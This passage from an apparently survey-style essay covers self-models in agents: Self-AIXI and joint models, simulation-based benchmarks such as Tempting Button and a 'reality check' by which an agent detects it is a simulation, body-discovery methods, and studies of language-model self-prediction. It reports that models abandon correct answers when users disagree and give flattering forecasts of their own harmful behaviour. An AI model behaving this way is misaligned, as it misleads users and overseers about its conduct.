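Suppose someone offers the controller's owner a bet on the hidden bit that pays 1 for a correct guess and costs 100 for a wrong one. The bet is worth taking only if confidence in the guess is above 100/101, or about 0.990. The controller takes at most three readings between resets, so confidence reaches 0.985 at best, which gives an expected loss of about 0.55. A fourth matching reading would raise confidence to 0.996 and turn this into an expected gain of about 0.61. The full environment model shows that holding for longer would make the bet profitable. The six-state model can't show this, because the controller never holds for that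 long.

Even slight randomness in the controller's actions can also prevent the model from staying small. If the controller held by accident one time in a hundred when it should have reset, runs of holds of any length would have a positive probability, and both the joint model and the restricted model would need infinitely many states. Random exploration, as in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, has the same effect. An agent could merge states that are rarely visited or nearly alike, but its model would then be an approximation, and the theorem would no longer apply.

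Baltieri and his co-authors also assume that neither the agent nor the environment changes its behaviour over time. If a controller learned to hold for longer, its five-state model would become false. To predict that controller, the joint model would need more states to represent what the controller had learned so far.

### Which model an agent needs

An agent doesn't need to forecast its own actions if its planner will actually make the later choices and its surroundings don't depend on how it chooses. The robot with the worn motor meets both conditions, so a hidden-state model is enough for it. The agent that has drunk whisky also meets them if its model treats the random moves as failures of its commands. But if an accident can change the agent's decision rule, or if another robot runs the same program, the agent needs information that a POMDP leaves out. It can get some of this information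 from a separate model of its policy, such as Self-AIXI's, or from a joint model. An agent that plans with a joint model still has to find out, or assume, what would happen if it took an action to which the model gives zero probability.

| | Hidden-state model | Separate self-model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A POMDP with the agent's body and memory in the state | Self-AIXI's two mixtures | The universes of Meulemans and colleagues, or the joint model of Baltieri and colleagues |
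| Predicts | Observations and rewards after any sequence of actions, including the effects of damage to the body | Percepts after any sequence of actions and, separately, the agent's own actions | The actions and observations that will occur together |
| Assumes | The planner will choose every later action, and beliefs will follow Bayes' rule exactly | In the prior, the agent's policy is no evidence about its environment | In Baltieri's version, the agent and environment behave in a fixed way; in Meulemans's convergence theorem, the true universe has positive weight |
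| Misses | Changes to the rule that chooses actions, and links between that rule and the rest of the world | Similarities between the agent and its surroundings, until experience reveals them | The results of actions that the agent never takes, unless the designer adds predictions for them |
| States needed for resetting and holding | Infinitely many predictive states, from one hidden bit | Three for the agent, and infinitely many for the environment | Five |

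## Self-models in trained agents

If an agent's surroundings react to its decision rule, the agent needs to know something about that rule. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) based a test for learning algorithms on this principle in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*.

### Environments that simulate the agent

An extended environment, unlike an ordinary one, receives the agent's policy as well as the history, much as the driver in Miles's desert problem could read the hitchhiker's brain. It can therefore run a copy of the agent on a history that never happened and base the reward on what the copy does. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent has to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well on average across many such environments.

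In their Tempting Button environment, the agent walks through a series of rooms, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button.

1. In a room with a button, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for doing anything else.
2. In a room without one, the environment takes the history so far, changes the latest observation to "there is a button", and shows the altered history to a copy of the agent.
3. If the copy pushes the imaginary button, the real agent gets −1. If not, it gets 1. What the real agent does in that room makes no difference.

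An agent that pushes real and imaginary buttons with probability p earns an average of

0.25 × (2p − 1) + 0.75 × (1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

per step. Never pushing earns 0.5 and always pushing earns −0.5, although every push of a real button is rewarded.

An ordinary environment must respond in the same way to two agents with the same history, even if only one of them would have pushed a button had there been one. Simulating a copy of the agent can show whether it would push the button without leaving a trace in the real agent's memory. If the real agent were shown a button and the room were then reset to have none, the agent would remember the button, and the memory might change what it did next.

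Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, and all four scored below 0, the score for choosing by coin toss. Q-learning scored −0.449, and three neural-network methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, scored −0.467, −0.498 and −0.242. By the formula above, these scores correspond to pushing about 95, 97, 100 and 74 per cent of the time.

These algorithms learn from the rewards that follow their actions, but an agent willing to push is penalized in rooms where there is nothing to push. The same algorithms quickly learned to take one box in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is a copy of the agent with the same training. The copy and the agent make the same choice at the same step, so the reward immediately follows the choice, and trial and error is enough to learn from it.

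Tempting Button tests a self-model in the sense of an agent's ability to predict its own actions. A few of the full battery's 25 environments instead concern the agent's program. One rewards the agent for computing its actions quickly, and another for behaving as if it had a particular learning rate. Each environment also runs with its rewards reversed, so an agent that ignores its surroundings scores 0.

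Alexander and colleagues also tested a modification called the reality check. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts as usual. If not, it infers that it is a simulation and repeats its first action forever. A real history always passes the check, so the modification doesn't change the agent's behaviour in ordinary environments.

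| Agent | Score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The check helped all four standard algorithms. One environment, for example, rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been 0. The simulated copy of the agent soon finds an action in this altered history that it would not have taken, and from then on it repeats one fixed action. The environment then rewards that action, which any learner can discover. The check therefore raises scores by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour simpler, even if the agent gets no better at predicting it.

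The highest-scoring agent was "Simple", which takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the same observation. It cannot represent what it would do elsewhere. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to the simplicity of their environments, which they chose for theoretical interest. A high score on this battery is therefore weak evidence of a self-model. However, the failures in Tempting Button show that standard algorithms lack a useful one.

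### Finding the body in the picture

A robot that learns from camera images needs to know which part of the image is its own body. Engineers often give it a mask that marks those pixels. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the robot work this out by moving.

One system compresses three camera frames into 2,048 numbers and reserves 32 of them for the agent. A second network receives only those 32 numbers and the robot's planned actions, and predicts how the numbers will change over up to ten steps. A decoder then reconstructs the future image from the predicted agent numbers and the old numbers for the rest of the scene. Training reduces the pixel error in this image. Since 32 numbers can't hold the whole scene, they come to describe whatever the robot's actions affect most predictably, which is mainly its own arm.

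The boundary can change as the robot works. When the robot opens a door, the system predicts the arm's movement but not the door's. Once the robot has picked up a hammer, the system predicts the hammer's movement along with the arm's, whereas a fixed mask of the robot's body would leave the hammer out.

This is a self-model in the sense that it represents where the agent is. It takes the robot's actions as input rather than predicting them, and it contains nothing about the robot's program.

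Nunes and colleagues added the system to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns to control robots from images, and tested it on 25 simulated tasks with five runs each. The system improved on plain DrQ-v2 in 17 of them. It also did better overall than SEAR, which gets a perfect mask from the simulator, and was competitive with Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of the whole scene. Its advantage was largest in tasks with tools. It showed no gain on a benchmark with distracting backgrounds, perhaps because it has to use capacity to reconstruct irrelevant pixels.

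Part of the improvement may come from exploration. The robot moves randomly for its first 25,000 steps, because a robot that pursued rewards from the start moved in too few ways to learn what its body looks like. In a closer study of the door task, these random movements noticeably helped. But reserving more than 32 numbers for the agent made performance worse, which suggests that separating body from scene also matters.

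### Changes the agent causes

Predictability is an imperfect guide to what belongs to the agent. A robot that has only ever walked on Earth can predict the pull of gravity, and may learn to treat it as an effect of its own steps. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, separate the two by comparing each action with inaction:

self-caused change = E[x′ | x, a] − E[x′ | x, do nothing].

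A single network learns to predict the total change from the present observation x to the next observation x′ after each action, including doing nothing. Suppose a pole on a cart has begun to fall, and its angular velocity will rise by 0.05 if the agent does nothing. If the network predicts a change of −0.25 after a push, the predicted effect of gravity is 0.05 and that of the push is −0.30.

Wilkins and Stathis tested the method on a cart and pole, on an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road, and on a three-dimensional scene viewed from a rotating platform. In the Atari game, the method separated the chicken's movements from those of the cars. In the three-dimensional scene, it recovered both the agent's turn and the platform's turn, even when the two were in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. Most of the evidence is images and graphs, so the method is hard to compare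 with others.

In the road game, the self-caused changes show where the agent is, so the experiment relates to the same sense of "self-model" as Ego-Foresight. But Wilkins and Stathis point out that their agent does not recognise the chicken as a body. The method also covers only one step ahead, so if the cart is still rolling from the agent's previous push, the movement counts as external.

### Reading a position from a network

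Agents may also develop self-models that nobody designed. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) looked for such self-models in agents that had learned to reach a staircase in a 15-by-15-square room, built with software from the game NetHack. In the main experiments, each agent saw only a small window centred on itself and used a recurrent network as memory.

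The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Each probe had to guess the agent's column and row. It learned from 200,000 examples and faced 30,000 new ones. The researchers left out squares near the walls, where the view would have given the position away. The most accurate probes read the memory's cell state, and their guesses were right this often, in per cent:

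| Agent's view | Chance | Empty room | Monsters | Teleportation traps | Both, unlit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 squares | 9.1 | 37.4 | 67.4 | 47.3 | 30.4 |
| 3 × 3 squares | 7.7 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 36.3 | 30.4 |

The networks carry information about the agent's position that its current view does not contain. This information may count as a self-model if the term means a representation of where the agent is, like the corridor agent's belief about its square. The experiment doesn't test whether the agents can predict their own actions or describe their own programs.

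Decoding an agent's position from its network does not show that the agent has a self-model, even in the first sense, because a probe can decode information that the network never uses. To show that the agent relies on this information, a researcher would have to alter the activity that encodes the position and check whether the agent then moves as if it were somewhere else. Immertreu and colleagues leave such tests to future work and concede that they have not separated a self-model from a world model. They follow Antonio Damasio's theory of consciousness, which bases the self-model on signals from inside the body, but their agents had no internal state, such as hunger or battery charge, to monitor.

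The percentages are also a poor measure of how much information an agent has. In an earlier experiment, the agent's input included the whole map, and therefore its position, but in the room with traps the probes were right only about 9 per cent of the time, against 6.7 per cent by chance. Each figure comes from ten repetitions that retrained the probe but not the agent, so a difference between two rooms may only reflect how one particular agent turned out.

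### Language models as self-predictors

A language-model agent writes text, uses tools and reads the results. A single network predicts each next word in this record, in both the agent's actions and its observations. Meulemans and colleagues therefore regard these agents as the practical counterpart of their joint model. A network trained on records of agents that predict one another also makes its forecast directly, without simulating an endless chain of mutual predictions. Written reasoning can improve the forecast by adding computation, though it adds no new observations.

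A language model chooses each word by drawing from its own predictions, so in that narrow sense it always predicts itself correctly. It is harder for the model to predict what it would do in a situation it isn't in. In experiments on this question, a self-model means a model's predictions of its own actions. Most of these experiments also test whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack.

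According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test of introspection in 2024. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on records of its behaviour. Song and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025, which is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. They found no advantage beyond this effect. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that models predict themselves better than others can because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing.

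Two studies from 2026 found evidence that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) forbade written reasoning so that a model could not draft its reply and read off the answer. In one task, models had to name the word that would appear at a given position, from first to tenth, in their own reply, and scored between 38 and 60 per cent. In other tasks, they had to predict their choice in an ethical dilemma or identify which of several similar questions had produced a given reply. Across all tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average (p = 0.021). However, comparing a model with the average of its peers does not rule out Song's explanation.

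In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help others predict its answers. A second model saw the first model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted what the first model would answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects. The second model made these predictions with and without the first model's explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent, for example, would remove 20 per cent of the errors.

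Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even if those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanation of itself contains information specific to that model. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the groups changed places, it swerved and hit the men.

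### Negative results

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models simple questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one arithmetic problem, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

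A model whose answers change in only 5 per cent of cases can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a fixed guess. Models showed some skill by this measure, and reinforcement learning raised it in three families of open models. But no model was consistently the best predictor of its own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could, although one pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

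*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines, a linear classifier matched the model's own performance using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. A model may therefore need only the wording of the question to do well on those tests.

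Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made the broadest comparison, with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, separately for each school or university subject. The model then had to predict these rates. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for no relation:

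| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast of its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its forecast of its own behaviour, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts of their own behaviour, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
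| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's forecasts also matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" mainly made the forecasts more flattering. Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

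Models differed from one another in ways they could have predicted. In some tests of tool-using agents, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to predict its reply to a single prompt because the computation that produces the reply is available when it reads the prompt. A tendency that shows only across many situations is not present in any one computation. This would explain why Naphade's models predicted their next few words well, but not why Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage, since many of their questions also concerned single prompts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access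 mixed. On present evidence, any such access is small and depends on the task.

The theory of self-predicting agents requires an agent's forecasts of its own actions to become accurate, but it doesn't require privileged access. An outsider with the same prior and record of actions as Self-AIXI could predict its policy just as well. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models how they had behaved in other conditions, the correlation between the models' forecasts and their actual behavior reached only 0.19, while a separate model given the same records reached 0.28. Catt and colleagues tested whether better forecasts lead to better actions in five small games, but Blandfort and Pawar did not test this.

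Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to users 40 per cent of the time and learns to predict that rate. If the training also lowers the rate to 25 per cent, the prediction is 15 percentage points too high. Blandfort and Pawar observed a shift of this kind when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The designer of a joint agent has the same problem. The shift need not be large, though. Zeng and colleagues updated the correct answers during training as the model changed, and this made no significant difference to the results.
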